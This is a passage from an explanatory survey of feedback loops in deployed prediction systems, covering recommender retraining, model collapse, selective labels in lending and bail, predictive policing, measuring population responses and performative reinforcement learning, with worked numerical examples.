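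A field experiment suggests that a loop can also get stuck by showing too little of something people want. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep, for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after one such video appeared.

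In a sample of 200,000 users, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to retraining. They argue that the platform had shown some users less celebrity content than they wanted, so it collected too little evidence to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and later recommendations included more related content. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but the platform did not separately randomize whether the recommender learned from the responses. A lasting change in users' habits could explain part of the increase, although they also found that the mix of recommended content had shifted.

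If their explanation is right, the users' taste for celebrity videos was a stable signal that ordinary retraining had missed for lack of data. Lenders face the same problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Models trained on model output

Language models learn from text that increasingly includes the output of earlier models, which led to a debate about "model collapse" in 2024. Hardt cites *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) among the work showing that models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose parts of the original distribution. He cites *Is model collapse inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) among the replies showing that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize this repeated training.

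In Hardt's analysis, human text is the stable signal. Suppose each new training set combines a share q of text from the latest model with a share 1 − q of new human text, and the new model reproduces the frequencies in that set exactly. Each round then multiplies the model's difference from human text by q. With only 10% human text, the difference shrinks tenfold in 22 rounds. The difference still approaches zero if the human share falls towards zero slowly enough. For example, if the human shares in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the difference after n rounds is 1/(n+1) of its original size. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the difference only shrinks towards half its original size.

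With no human text, q is 1 and the model doesn't change. The model doesn't collapse in this analysis because the training sets are assumed to be infinitely large. In a constructed example with finite data, each model trains on 1,000 words generated by its predecessor. A word with a frequency of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next training set, after which no later model can produce it. The word's average frequency over many runs stays the same, as in Hardt's result, but each run loses its rare words one after another. If people write 100 of the 1,000 words in each round, a lost word has nearly a 10% chance of returning each time.

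Keeping old data also prevents the loss. Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 human words, and each round adds 1,000 generated ones and deletes nothing. No word in the pool can vanish. The kth batch makes up 1/k of the pool when it is added, so the random variance it adds to a word's frequency is at most 1/k² times the variance of a single batch. The total stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, times the variance of a single batch, however many rounds there are. The models therefore remain close to the original human text, even though its share of the pool approaches zero.

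However, although accumulating data protects rare content well, it corrects an unrepresentative starting pool very slowly because the pool also retains its errors. Hardt calculates that if each round adds r units of human text and g units of generated text, the difference from human text shrinks roughly as t^(−r/(r+g)) after t rounds. With equal amounts, a tenfold improvement takes about 100 times as many rounds. If only a tenth of the new text is human, it takes ten billion times as many. With that same mix, a developer who discards old data needs 22 rounds for a tenfold improvement.

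These calculations assume that generated text is a random sample from the model's distribution. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) found that this property largely determines whether biases grow. They studied systems that record a model's outputs and later train on them, and they tested image classification, labelling the roles of people and objects in pictures, and language generation. Models whose outputs behaved like samples from the training data were more stable, and they used this finding to design a method for stabilizing the others.

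A constructed example shows why sampling matters. Suppose people label 60% of the cooks in a set of pictures as women, and a model cannot tell from the pictures which cooks those are. If the model samples its labels, it also chooses "woman" 60% of the time, so adding its labels to the data leaves the share of women unchanged. If it always gives the more common label, it chooses "woman" every time. The share then rises to 80% when the model labels half of the next dataset and people label the rest.

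The second kind of model can also lock in a mistake. If the first dataset happens to contain only 40% women, the model labels every cook a man. The next dataset, half of which is labeled by people, contains 30% women, so the model's answer never changes. People would have to supply more than five sixths of the labels before "woman" became the more common label. A model that sampled its labels would recover with any fixed share of human labels, because the error would shrink every round.

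## Decisions that determine which outcomes are observed

A model's mistake can keep appearing correct even if the model changes nobody's behaviour and never trains on its own output, because decisions based on its predictions determine which outcomes are observed. A lender learns only whether the borrowers it approved repay, and a court learns only whether the defendants it released return. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized this for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. In medicine, a closely related problem is called verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients go on to the definitive examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to work from 1983.

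With selective labels, the deployed model determines which people's outcomes are recorded in the training data, even if the population does not change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes this feedback loop from the one in which high interest rates cause defaults, although both can occur at the same bank.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. A tumour is there whether or not a doctor orders a scan, so a later scan may still find it. But if a bank refuses a loan, the applicant never repays or defaults on it, so no later investigation can recover the outcome.

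### Why underestimates last

Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender 1 unit and a default costs 4, so lending breaks even at a repayment rate of 0.80. The lender makes 10 trial loans to each new group of applicants and then approves a group as long as its recorded repayment rate is at least 0.80. A group with a true rate of 0.85 falls below that threshold if 7 or fewer of the 10 borrowers repay, which happens with probability 0.18. The group then gets no more loans, so its record never changes and the lender never corrects the mistake.

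A group with a true rate of 0.75 passes the trial by mistake with probability 0.53. The lender then makes more loans to the group, which move its recorded rate towards 0.75 until the lender rejects the group. Over time, the only errors left are underestimates.

Frequent updating makes the good group more likely to be permanently excluded. If the lender recalculates the rate after every loan, the group has to be above the threshold each time, so a few early defaults can exclude it. Its chance of permanent exclusion rises from 0.18 to about 0.55. With a single review after 100 loans, the chance would be 0.07.

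The lender's own tests may not reveal the problem, because they use the same incomplete records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

### Retraining on accepted cases alone

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which retraining leads to the worst possible result even though the population doesn't react to the model. Every applicant would repay a loan. Nine in ten have a feature x = −1, and the rest have x = 1. The model's score is θx, with θ between 0 and some upper limit, and the lender approves applicants who score at least 0.

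Training on all applicants gives θ = 0, which approves everyone. But any positive θ rejects the nine in ten applicants who have x = −1. The remaining borrowers have x = 1 and all repay, so training on them pushes θ to its upper limit. This population's sensitivity is zero, so retraining on complete data would find the stable model, θ = 0, in one round, whereas retraining on accepted applicants alone finds it only if it starts there.

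Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy keeps rejected applicants in the training data and replaces each missing outcome with a range. The lender has to know that an applicant's chance of repaying lies between l and u. Robust retraining, as they call it, then minimizes a smooth upper bound on the applicant's expected loss over that range, while accepted applicants count with their real outcomes. If ρ is below 1, the robust models eventually stay within about

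κ / (1−ρ)

of the stable model, where κ is the largest difference the missing outcomes can make to one round of fitting. The bound on κ shrinks when the lender rejects fewer people or knows narrower ranges. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robust models settle.

In the example above, a lender that knows nothing about rejected applicants has to use the range from 0 to 1. The robust fit is then about 0.105 (if the upper limit is higher than that). This is close to the correct value of 0, but the lender still rejects the same nine in ten. A small error in the parameters can therefore leave every wrong rejection uncorrected.

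To narrow the ranges, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar applicants repay at similar rates. Suppose the chance of repaying changes by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between two applicants' features. An applicant half a unit away from accepted borrowers who repay 60% of the time must then have a chance between 52.5% and 67.5%. A lender can't determine this limit from applicants above the cutoff, because repayment might drop sharply just below it. In one experiment, the researchers estimated the limit from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

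They tested the method in a lending simulation based on FICO scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. When the lender knew the correct limit on how fast repayment rates change, the ranges for rejected applicants narrowed to an average width of about 0.08, and robust retraining came closer to the stable model than the alternatives tested. A method that reused data from earlier deployments did almost exactly as well as training on accepted cases alone. Older data can keep a learner from overreacting to its latest effect, as no-regret learning shows, but they contain no outcomes for the kinds of applicants that every earlier model rejected.

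Medical researchers sometimes use expert judgement in place of missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. The study scores models against recorded outcomes where these are certain, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened for the other patients. The method is only as good as those guesses. If doctors stop treatment because they share a mistaken belief about who recovers, experts with the same belief will confirm it.

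Even when every outcome is observed, a model may not be able to recover enough information from its input to predict outcomes well. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* studies the prediction of acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, from electrocardiograms. It examines which patients have a label and how much information about the diagnosis the model can recover from the electrocardiogram.

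### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Sometimes the decisions themselves vary enough to show part of what is missing. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses the fact that some decision makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. To compare a model with the strict judge:

1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, all of whom have a recorded outcome.
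2. Let the model pick the 10 riskiest and count them as detained.
3. Compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did.

The comparison doesn't require the outcome of any detained defendant, but it does require that the two judges see similar cases. It can't assess a rule that would release people whom even the lenient judge detains. The lenient judge also made the first 10 detentions, so if that judge chose them especially well, the model would look better than it is.

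Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to bail hearings in New York City, where judges may by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Among the 1% of defendants with the highest risk predicted by the algorithm, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

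The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth had a detention rate 6.6 percentage points higher and 9.9% fewer missed appearances. Starting from the lenient judges' releases and detaining the defendants with the highest predicted risk, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate 2.8 points, or a 20.1% reduction by raising it the full 6.6 points.

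Kleinberg and colleagues checked both assumptions. Within the same courthouse, month and weekday, defendants' average characteristics didn't vary with the judge's leniency. To look for special skill, the researchers trained a model on the lenient judges' releases and applied it to the stricter judges' releases. The model's predictions were about right. If the lenient judges had special skill, they would have released people who were safer than their records suggested, and the model would have predicted too few missed appearances among the people the stricter judges released.

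Their best-known estimates depend on more than contraction. If the algorithm ranked all defendants and released as many as the judges did, missed appearances would fall by 24.7%. If it kept missed appearances constant, the share detained could fall from 26.4% to 15.4%. Both simulations release people whom judges had detained. Nobody observed what these defendants would have done if released, so the researchers assigned them the rate of missed appearances among released defendants with similar records.

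Unobserved factors matter most when decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges see and the data omit. If judges detain every young defendant with such a tattoo, the young defendants they release make young defendants as a whole look safer than they are. As a worst case, the researchers assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would have detained would have missed court if released. The algorithm still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed appearances or 44.2% of its reduction in the jail population, which corresponds to about 14% fewer missed appearances or 19% fewer people in jail. Most of the benefit came from detaining high-risk defendants whom judges had released, and the outcomes of those defendants are on record.

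When a judge's decisions differ from an algorithm's, the judge may be pursuing another goal rather than predicting badly. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) works out which assumptions allow researchers to tell mistakes from different preferences or private information. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied Rambachan's framework to the same New York data. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on Rambachan's study, the average judge makes systematic mistakes on an estimated 24% of defendants when the analysis considers race and whether the charge is a felony. The report also quotes Rambachan's caution that the effect of replacing people with algorithms depends on how people's mistakes compare with the value of their private information.

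That private knowledge seems to be real but uncommon. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm. The other 10% performed better, which an average over all judges would hide, and they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

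*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can calculate only a range for some measures of performance if the decision maker sees information that is missing from the data. For example, suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants and 90% of those repay. The repayment rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

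An exact answer requires that the decision be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record, and that every kind of person have some chance of approval. A fixed cutoff violates the second condition. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation, a standard estimator that relies on that condition diverged.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating systems under selective labels, which they demonstrated on a criminal justice case. But methods that rely on differences between people's decisions no longer have the data they need once an algorithm makes those decisions consistent. If every judge followed the same risk score, nobody could use contraction to evaluate the score's next version.

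### Lending to some people at random

A lender can restore the missing variation by approving a few rejected applicants at random. In the constructed example, suppose a group has repaid 7 of its 10 trial loans and 1,000 of its members apply every year. The lender approves a random 5% of them, or 50 people. If the true repayment rate is 0.85, there is a 79% chance that at least 41 of the 50 repay, which brings the group's observed repayment rate back up to the bar. The lender can then earn an average of 250 units a year by lending to all 1,000 applicants. If the true rate is 0.75, the 50 loans lose 12.5 units on average.

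To combine these loans with ordinary ones in a training set, the lender gives each a weight of 20, the inverse of its 5% chance of approval. The weighted sample then represents all applicants on average, provided everyone had a chance of approval and the lender recorded that chance correctly. The random loans must also have the usual terms, since a higher interest rate could itself cause defaults. Very small chances of approval produce very large weights, which make the estimates noisy.

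Algorithms for one-sided feedback decide when to keep exploring. Computer scientists call the problem "apple tasting", because a sorter can only find out whether an apple is good by biting into it. A simple approach is to give each group the benefit of the doubt. After n loans to a group that will have T applicants in total, the lender adds a margin of

√(log T / n)

to the recorded repayment rate and rejects the group only if the sum is below 0.80. The margin is large at first and shrinks as evidence accumulates. With T = 10,000, it is 0.96 after 10 loans, so 7 repayments out of 10 no longer lead to rejection.

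By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at most a 1/T probability that this rule ever rejects a group whose true rate is at least 0.80. The tradeoff is extra lending to groups below that rate. If a group's true rate is g below 0.80, the lender needs a number of loans proportional to (log T)/g² to detect the shortfall. Each loan loses 5g on average, so the total loss is proportional to (log T)/g. The total also can't exceed 5gT, the loss from lending to everyone. The worst case over all values of g is therefore proportional to √(T log T), so the average loss per applicant goes to zero as T grows.

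The original rule has no such guarantee. If the lender updates after every loan, the rule loses about 1,370 units on the 0.85 group with 10,000 applicants and about 137,000 with a million, because a wrong rejection costs money for as long as people keep applying. Giving the benefit of the doubt costs almost nothing on that group. On the 0.75 group, it costs up to roughly 920 units with 10,000 applicants and 1,380 with a million, whereas the original rule loses fewer than 7. A lender with few applicants may therefore have little reason to explore.

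These calculations treat each group separately and assume that repayment rates stay fixed. Valdrighi and colleagues cite Harris and colleagues, who bound regret when applicants alter their features to get approved, and Zhao and colleagues, who extend that work to noisy outcomes. Both studies assume that people change their features but not their true outcomes.

The bounds also don't account for who is harmed by the exploration. In the 0.75 group, about 12 of the 50 randomly approved borrowers default, and they may end up in debt with a damaged credit record. In bail decisions, exploring means releasing defendants whom the court would otherwise detain, which can harm people who never agreed to take part. In medicine, it can mean an invasive test for a patient who probably doesn't need one. A decision maker can reduce these harms by exploring mainly near the cutoff, where the expected loss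 is small, and by excluding cases where one bad outcome would be severe. But the groups furthest below the cutoff then remain unobserved, including any that the model has badly underestimated.

Refusing to explore also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. The 0.85 group loses access to credit because of a few early defaults by other people. Chance also affects decisions in systems that don't explore deliberately. In New York, a defendant's freedom already depended partly on which judge was working that day, and this randomness made the bail study possible. An institution that plans a lottery can limit the risks and tell people about it.

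### Patrols and the crimes they find

Police records can have the same bias. Officers mostly discover crime where they patrol, and a system that predicts crime from those records sends them back there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The crime rate in each area stays fixed. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls therefore represents the record of crime in area A and is also the chance that the police go there.

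If the two areas have equal crime rates, the patrols settle on a random split rather than an equal one. The split follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, area A's share averages 60% and usually ends up between 50% and 70%. The police never learn that the crime rates are equal, because each area's record grows in proportion to the patrols it gets.

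If the crime rates in two areas differ at all, the share of patrols going to the area with more crime approaches 100%. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the crime rate is 10% in one area and 11% in the other. They call this a runaway feedback loop because a fair allocation of patrols would be about 48% and 52%.

For rates this close, however, the loop works too slowly to matter. Ignoring chance, when the count for the 10% area grows by a factor of k, the count for the 11% area grows by a factor of k to the power 1.1. If the counts start equal, the 11% area gets 90% of patrols only after the 10% area's count has grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Over any realistic period, the starting records would matter much more than the one-point difference in crime.

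The loop can run much faster if the differences are larger and old records fade. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland using estimates of daily drug use and past police records, with 1% of the balls disappearing each day. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the area with more crime. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share sent there under the urn model moved towards 100%.

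Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive no matter where the police are. If reported and discovered incidents count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols. This is much closer to the correct share of 56.7%, but the error never disappears.

The proposed correction discards some of the discovered incidents, keeping each with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose area A gets 90 of 100 patrols, area B gets 10, and one patrol in ten finds a crime in either area. The police discover 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. They keep 10% of those in A and 90% of those in B, which adds an average of 0.9 to each record and correctly shows equal crime rates. Incidents reported by residents stay in the data, since patrols don't influence them.

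This has the same effect on average as the inverse weights in lending, and it also requires some patrols in every area. If the police always went to the area with the higher prediction, the other area's share would be zero and they would discard every incident they discovered. In the example, they already discard 8.2 of the 10 records on average.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial prediction system, without changing the system. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the original version's allocations varied widely from run to run. The corrected version's predictions fluctuated around the true ratio but were still noisy.

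The simulation generated its crimes from assumed rates, so it doesn't show how PredPol affected a real city. The correction also relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search people more often in one neighbourhood, each patrol there finds more crime than elsewhere even when the true rates are equal, and adjusting for the number of patrols can't remove that difference.

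## Measuring how a population responds over time

Whether retraining settles depends on the gain b and on how fast people react, and an institution has to estimate both from people's behaviour. The sensitivity ε is harder to estimate, because it is the largest response over all possible pairs of models. Comparing the data from two deployed models gives only a lower bound on ε, so a test can show that a convergence condition fails but not that it holds everywhere. An institution can realistically measure the gain near the model it already uses.

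### Short tests of slow populations

As a constructed example, take the one-dimensional model with b = 1.2 and δ = 0.2, so that a fifth of the remaining response happens in each round. If the institution raises its prediction by 1 and keeps it there, the mean outcome after n rounds has moved by

1.2 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The measured response is 0.24 after one round and doesn't pass 1, the level above which retraining diverges, until the ninth. The error grows by 4% per round from the start, because the factor 1 − δ(1−b) is 1.04. An analyst who took 0.24 for the gain would instead expect each retraining to remove 76% of the error.

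Extrapolation can shorten the test. Under geometric decay, each round adds 1 − δ times as much as the round before. The first two rounds add 0.24 and 0.192, a ratio of 0.8, so δ is 0.2 and the full response is 0.24/0.2 = 1.2. But this estimate is very sensitive to small errors. If noise lowers the measured total after two rounds from 0.432 to 0.42, the estimated full response falls to 0.96 and retraining looks safe. If noise raises the total to 0.444, the estimate rises to 1.6. Comparing two groups with a standard error of 0.012 takes about 14,000 people in each when individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

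The extrapolation also assumes that everyone reacts at the same speed. Suppose 0.4 of a total response of 1.2 has δ = 0.5 and the remaining 0.8 has δ = 0.05.

| Rounds since the change | Response with one speed | Response with two speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| eventually | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The two populations look identical after one round. For the second population, extrapolating from the first two rounds gives a gain of 0.56, less than half the true value. Its response doesn't exceed 1 until round 28, or seven years if the bank retrains every quarter.

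### Experiments on part of the population

In a staged rollout, the institution gives a new model to one randomly chosen group first and keeps the old model for the others until later. The waiting groups show what would have happened without the new model, so comparing the groups removes the effect of a recession that affects everyone equally. This works if each group's outcomes depend only on its own predictions and the institution keeps both models fixed during the test.

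Traffic violates the first condition. If an app tells 5% of drivers that a side road is empty, the road stays nearly empty and the measured gain is close to zero, but telling every driver would fill the road. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the new model. If that happens after two rounds, the institution must again extrapolate beyond them.

The institution can also add random noise to each person's prediction and measure how outcomes change with it. If the population responds slowly, it matters how long the noise lasts. In the example with δ = 0.2, if everyone gets fresh noise each round, the latest noise has an effect of 0.24 per unit, the previous round's 0.192, the one before that 0.154, and so on. To find the ten-round response of 1.07, the institution has to estimate ten effects and add them up. If it keeps each person's noise constant for ten rounds, it can estimate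 the total directly. With 10,000 people, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, constant noise gives a standard error of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for fresh noise. But each person's prediction is then off by the same amount for ten rounds.

Lenders can rarely run such an experiment, because they would have to assign interest rates at random. Regulators and academics usually can't experiment on a platform at all. Adjusting for differences between users is a poor substitute, at least when users choose their own treatment. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) checked estimates from a plain difference in means, exact matching, regression adjustment and inverse weighting against a randomized experiment on the same target population. In all cases but one, the estimate had the opposite sign to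 the experimental result.

### Predicting outcomes from past predictions

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when an institution can learn how predictions affect outcomes from its ordinary records. They train a second model to predict a person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. If this model captures the true effect of the prediction, the institution can use it to forecast outcomes under a new predictive model before deploying that model. The method assumes that deployment doesn't change people's features, which fails when people game a credit score. It also assumes that each person is affected only by their own prediction, which fails when congestion makes one person's outcome depend on the predictions others receive.

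Even when both hold, the records may not be enough to determine the gain. Suppose the deployed model always predicts 2x for a person with feature x, and outcomes average 3x. The data fit a direct effect of 3x with a gain of 0, a direct effect of x with a gain of 1, or a direct effect of 0.6x with a gain of 1.2. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because people with the same x always get the same prediction.

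Adding random noise to the predictions solves this, and some institutions already do so, for example to protect privacy. For each kind of person, the noisy predictions have to cover the values that the new model would predict, so a small amount of noise supports conclusions only about models similar to the current one.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that a deterministic model can be enough to identify the prediction's effect if the model is more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the model predicts 2x + x² and outcomes average 3x + 1.2x². If the direct effect of x is linear and the prediction adds an effect proportional to its value, all the curvature comes from the prediction, so the gain must be 1.2. But if the direct effect can also be curved, a gain of 0 fits equally well, and the data can't show which assumption is right.

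Successful retraining removes this source of evidence. If outcomes average s(x) plus b times the prediction, a flexible model that has become stable predicts s(x)/(1−b). This prediction is a multiple of the direct effect s(x), so it is no more complex than s(x), and the condition fails. An institution therefore learns least about its gain from the data it collects after retraining has settled.

Researchers can also measure a label's effect at a cutoff. People just above and just below it have nearly the same features but get different labels, so a jump in outcomes there measures the label's effect, provided everything else that affects outcomes changes smoothly at the cutoff. The estimate applies away from the cutoff only if the label has the same effect on everyone. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed using similar jumps in how platforms display content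 to find a lower bound on a firm's ability to change its users' behaviour.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census income records with simulated reactions. When none of the conditions held, including the prediction as an input made forecasts for a new model worse than leaving it out. When any one of them held, including the prediction gave reliable forecasts, while leaving it out led to errors that grew with the strength of the reaction. The simulated reactions were immediate. If people reacted slowly, the forecasting model would also need each person's earlier predictions, which are hard to tell apart if the deployed model barely changes between rounds.

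### Using the platform's own dynamics

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, get the necessary variation from changes in users' behaviour over time. In their model, next week's viewing is the sum of an effect of this week's viewing, an effect of the platform's action this week and a random shock. The platform sets each action from the latest viewing and its previous action, without any randomness.

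In a constructed example, a platform predicts each viewer's weekly hours as the average of the latest week's viewing and its previous prediction, and promotes videos accordingly. Two viewers both watched 10 hours this week, but last week's predictions for them were 4 and 8, so this week's are 7 and 9. If, across many such pairs, the viewer with the higher prediction watches an average of 0.48 hours more next week, the effect is 0.24 hours of viewing per predicted hour.

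The comparison needs shocks in two consecutive weeks. Last week's shock made the viewers differ and left them with different predictions, and this week's brought their viewing to the same level. If the platform ignored its previous predictions, it would now give both viewers the same prediction, so there would be nothing to compare. Cheng and colleagues prove that two such shocks are enough if they are independent, can move viewing to any level and affect the platform's actions. If all effects are linear, one shock can be enough, provided the investigator has records of at least two past steps.

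The 0.24 is only a one-week effect. If 80% of one week's viewing carries over to the next, the long-run response is 0.24/(1 − 0.8) = 1.2, as in the slow-response example.

The method also assumes that older viewing affects next week's viewing only through this week's viewing and prediction. Suppose the two viewers' predictions differed last week because one had watched 8 hours more, and each of those extra hours adds 0.01 hours of viewing next week through habit. The comparison would attribute this extra viewing to the platform and give 0.28 instead of 0.24, which raises the estimated long-run response to 1.4.

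Comparing only viewers with the same longer history would remove that error, but the longer the history, the fewer viewers share it. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender with 2,000 users and 751 rounds. One user's average rating for a recommended topic was about 4.76. Matching on one previous rating gave estimates between 4.68 and 4.74, even though the simulated users remembered their last three recommendations. Matching on three ratings left 4 of 27 rating histories without any data on that topic.

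The same problem arose with real data in the paper's 2023 preprint, where Cheng and colleagues estimated how avocado prices affected sales in the United States. When each history covered one past period of sales, they had observations at both high and low prices for every history. When it covered nine periods, 73 of 145 histories had no observation at a high price.

### Evidence from real systems

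Most figures for the strength of feedback in this literature are assumptions. Cheng and colleagues note that studies typically assume a model of how people and platforms interact or treat the strength of the effect as a free parameter. In the credit simulations, for instance, the researchers chose the value of ε, so a result at ε = 25 does not show whether any borrowers react that strongly.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's public schools used an early warning system that was retrained every year to predict whether pupils would graduate from high school on time. A high-risk label was supposed to be self-negating, because schools would give those pupils extra help to graduate on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 pupils from four cohorts.

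The system labelled pupils high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus an error margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. The researchers compared pupils within 0.01 of this cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Labelling pupils high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labelling them moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

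Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The statewide dataset was large, but only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cutoff for the first estimate. The jump that Farina and Perdomo cite from the 2025 version of the study is therefore less certain than they suggest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that nobody systematically recorded what help the pupils received, so even a precise estimate would not explain why a label worked or failed.

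Comparing predictions with outcomes is a poor way to measure the effect of the warnings, because most of the difference must come from errors in the model. Pupils did graduate more often than predicted, as they would if the warnings worked. But among White pupils with a true graduation rate of 80%, for example, the predicted chance was only about 35%. That gap of 45 points is far larger than any effect within the confidence intervals.

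The feedback in this system was also very slow. Each year's model was trained on the five most recent year groups whose graduation outcomes were known. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21, for example, used pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The earliest available scores date from 2013–14. On this schedule, the first model trained entirely on pupils who had received scores would have been the one for 2022–23, just before the system ended. A decade of yearly retraining therefore provides little evidence of where the process would have settled.

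Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomized trial of early warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. Random assignment avoids the shortage of pupils near a cutoff, but the trial's results came after one year, too soon to follow most pupils to graduation. Chronic absence fell slightly, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

Laboratory tasks give faster feedback. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, studied systems in which people make decisions with a model's advice and those decisions train the next model. They asked 1,408 participants to solve knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) with advice from models of varying quality. Participants improved on the advice at many levels of quality. Paying them for better solutions had no detectable benefit.

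These results form a curve showing how the quality of the resulting decisions depends on the quality of the advice. If each new model learns to match those decisions exactly, retraining follows the curve until advice and decisions are equally good. Decisions at that point may still be much worse than the best possible solutions. The curve may also have several points where advice and decisions are equally good, so the quality of the first model can determine where retraining ends.

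## Reinforcement learning when the policy changes its environment

A predictive model gives each person a score or a label. Many deployed systems instead choose a sequence of actions, and each action affects the situation in which they choose the next. For example, when a navigation app sends a driver onto the ring road, it also determines which junctions the driver reaches later.

Reinforcement learning treats such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in a state, such as the driver's location. The learner takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every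 step gives a return of 1/(1−γ) = 10.

Ordinary reinforcement learning lets actions change the state but assumes that the reward function and transition probabilities are fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both depend on the deployed policy. Its examples are recommender systems, which change who uses a platform and how, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. A policy is stable if, in the environment it produces, no other policy has a higher return. Retraining repeatedly finds the best policy for the latest environment and deploys it.

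### A choice between two routes

The simplest case has one state. In a constructed example, a navigation service sends each driver along route A with probability x and along route B otherwise. Congestion on A increases with x, so the reward for A is 1 − 0.8x, while the reward for B is always 0.5. The rewards are equal at x = 0.625, so this policy is stable, but the optimal policy uses A half as often.

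Retraining doesn't find the stable policy. If the service starts with x = 0, route A gives a reward of 1, so the best policy for that environment is x = 1. A's reward then falls to 0.2, and the next retraining goes back to x = 0. In a fixed environment the return is linear in x, so unless the routes give the same reward, the best policy is at one end of the range.

A penalty on uneven use gives the problem some curvature. Suppose the learner subtracts (λ/2)(x² + (1−x)²) from the return. Retraining then becomes

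x(t+1) = 0.5 + (0.5 − 0.8x(t)) / (2λ)

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by −0.4/λ, so retraining converges for any λ above 0.4.

| λ | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
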